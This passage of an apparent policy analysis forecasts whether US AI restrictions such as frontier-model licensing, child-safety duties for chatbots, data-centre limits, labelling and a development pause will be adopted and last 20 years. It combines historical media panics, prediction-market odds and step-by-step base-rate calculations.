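Officials have also used pressure instead of formal rules, as the FCC did over radio thrillers. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said such reviews should not become "the long-term default", according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. An executive order allows up to thirty days for review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that nobody has defined when that period starts or what happens when it ends.

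Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce. If they treat AI as they treated earlier media, protection will grow. The Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to film 37 years after first refusing to, and it protected video games in *Brown* 29 years after a federal judge ruled that they were not speech. At that pace, an AI law that courts upheld in 2030 would probably survive past 2050, though courts may move faster now that they protect films and games. Research papers already have strong protection, so a law that kept AI research secret would face a stricter test than one that licensed data centres.

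### Asilomar as a model for AI

In 1974 eleven biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and everyone did. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. More than 25,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Grady and Castro note that one signatory, Elon Musk, created a rival laboratory within a month.

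The cases differ because the biologists worked in a small academic field with no products to sell, and most of the Americans among them depended on the NIH for money. AI companies raise their own money and lose customers if they fall behind. A government that wanted to copy the NIH would need other leverage, such as access to chips or federal contracts.

Asilomar's principle of matching containment to risk is easier to apply to AI. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels. But the biologists could start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more about one bacterium. AI developers have to tighten their precautions as models improve, just when customers and investors have more to lose from delay.

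The Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that extended the NIH Guidelines to companies may be more useful to copy. A state could do the same with the standards due under the White House accord, unless Congress prevented it.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters thought a federal AI safety rule was unlikely in 2026. In Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, 820 forecasters put the chance at 21% in late July. Polymarket bettors put the chance of an AI safety bill at 9% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, but that question did not cover executive orders. A market on the Kalshi exchange, relayed in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, stood at 32% in March. Its bar was lower, since a law against using language models for one particular purpose would have counted.

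The forecast odds of US AI safety rules are higher for later deadlines. In September 2025, a question listed beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029. That December, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* showed a 71% chance of national safety requirements before 2031. The 35% figure deserves more weight because Manifold's users bet play money and few had traded on the question.

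In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a later date argued that companies would hold dangerous models back voluntarily, so governments would not need to act. The export-control directive came just after the survey closed, and it did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

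The wording of forecasting questions also matters for data centres. In mid-May, Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* stood at 93%, although no state was known to have passed a general halt by early December. The question covered a moratorium "anywhere in the United States", so traders may have expected a local law to count.

These platforms have a reasonable record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, where forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. People who forecast AI, in particular, may be weaker on politics. Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) points out that a well-known 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 was mostly right about the technology and mostly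 wrong about politics and culture.

### Licensing or auditing frontier models, step by step

This forecast is for a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to get a licence or pass an outside safety check. The closest past cases among the 21 panics are the four in which a government or public funder required approval in advance: film in Britain, film in the United States, recombinant DNA and European crops.

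The calculation uses odds so that each factor can multiply the previous result. A 25% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33.

1. **Base rate.** Four cases in 21, with Laplace's correction, give 5/23, or 22%. The odds are 0.28.
2. **Physical danger.** Two of the three biotechnology panics led to approval rules, compared with two of the other 18. Three cases are too few to justify the full increase, so this step only doubles the odds, to 0.56.
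3. **Point of control.** Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they need large data centres. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.83.
4. **Warnings and reviews.** Developers themselves warn of catastrophe, and officials already review some models before release. Multiplying by 1.5 again gives 1.25.
5. **Competition.** Rivalry with China and the industry's wealth make Congress less likely to act. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.75.

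Odds of 0.75 equal a 43% chance of adoption by the end of 2030, which is between the two long-range forecasts for the United States. The multipliers are judgements, and omitting the fourth step would lower the estimate to 33%, while omitting the fifth would raise it to 56%. A reasonable range is therefore 30–55%.

All four past approval systems lasted at least 20 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 (83%) chance of survival, or odds of 5 to 1. Rapid progress could make an AI rule obsolete, and companies will have a lot of money at stake, so halving the odds to 2.5 to 1 seems fair. Courts or a later Congress could also remove the rule. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) found that major repeals between 1877 and 2012 came in bursts, when a united majority returned to power after a long time in the minority. Multiplying the odds by 0.8 for these risks gives 2 to 1, or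 67%, with a range of 55–80%.

The chance that the United States adopts such a rule by 2030 and keeps it for 20 years is then 43% of 67%, or about 29%. The European Union already has binding rules on frontier models, so the only question there is whether they will last. Their chances look somewhat better, perhaps 65–85%, because several institutions would have to agree to repeal them.

### The other restrictions

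**Child protection.** The earlier panics produced at least 12 rules or groups of rules aimed at children. Seven lasted 20 years: France's comics law, game ratings in the United States and Germany, and the American rules on children's advertising, the V-chip, children's privacy and school internet filters. Five did not: the broadcasters' family hour, two federal bans on sexual material online, the state bans on violent games and South Korea's curfew. By Laplace's rule, the chance that a similar rule lasts 20 years is 8/14, or 57% (odds of 1.33).

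Most of the failed restrictions tried to keep children away from certain material or a service, whereas the chatbot laws in New York and California mainly impose duties on companies. Tripling the odds for that difference gives 4 to 1, and reducing them by a quarter for the unsettled free-speech question gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of lasting. The tripling would not apply to a law that barred minors from AI companions altogether, so its chance of lasting would be about 50%.

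**Local limits on data centres.** Most pauses are designed to expire within a few years, and fewer than 5% are likely to last 20 years in their present form. Rules with no end date are closer to New York's pinball ban, Marshfield's arcade ban and Cambridge's DNA ordinance, which all lasted. Under Laplace's rule of succession, three successes in three cases give a probability of 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1. But historians are more likely to remember long-lived bans, and towns give up far more tax revenue by refusing a data centre than by refusing an arcade. Halving the odds for these two reasons, then cutting them by a quarter because states may override local rules, gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that a rule with no end date will last.

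**Labelling and disclosure.** Film ratings, warning labels on albums, game ratings, television ratings and European labels on modified food have all lasted more than 20 years. With five out of five lasting, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 probability that the next such measure will last, or odds of 6 to 1. But four of the five schemes are voluntary, and American courts can strike down a compulsory label as forced speech, as an appeals court did with the "18" label in California's games law. Reducing the odds by a quarter to account for this gives 4.5 to 1.

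Federal politicians may also override state disclosure laws. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* gave a 34% chance of a federal block on most state AI rules before 2030, again with few traders. Labels could also become pointless if nearly everything people read involves AI. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 to account for both risks gives 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

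**A general ban or pause.** Two of the 21 panics led to something like a national ban, on lending libraries in Austria and on game consoles in China. That gives a probability of 3/23, or odds of 0.15. Countries compete over AI and investors have so much at stake that the odds should be lower. Dividing them by three leaves about a 5% chance that the United States will halt the development of more capable models by 2030. Neither past ban lasted 20 years, so the starting estimate for a halt lasting that long is 1/4. Italy's long rejection of nuclear power is a reason to raise that estimate, but most proposals for AI are for temporary pauses, so it stays at 25%. The combined chance of a halt that lasts is about 1%. A disaster before 2030 would raise it considerably.

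The ranges below allow for errors in the multipliers and cover rules that remain legally in force, including dormant ones. Only half of the 14 lasting restrictions in the record were laws that officials still regularly enforced after 20 years, so the chance of active enforcement is lower in every row.

| Restriction in the United States | Adopted by the end of 2030 | Lasts 20 years, if adopted | Both |
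|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to protect children who use chatbots | Already adopted | 65–85% | 65–85% |
| Local data-centre limits with no end date | Already adopted | 45–70% | 45–70% |
| Labelling and disclosure | Already adopted | 60–85% | 60–85% |
| Federal licensing or auditing of frontier models | 30–55% | 55–80% | 15–45% |
| National ban or pause | 2–10% | 15–40% | Under 5% |
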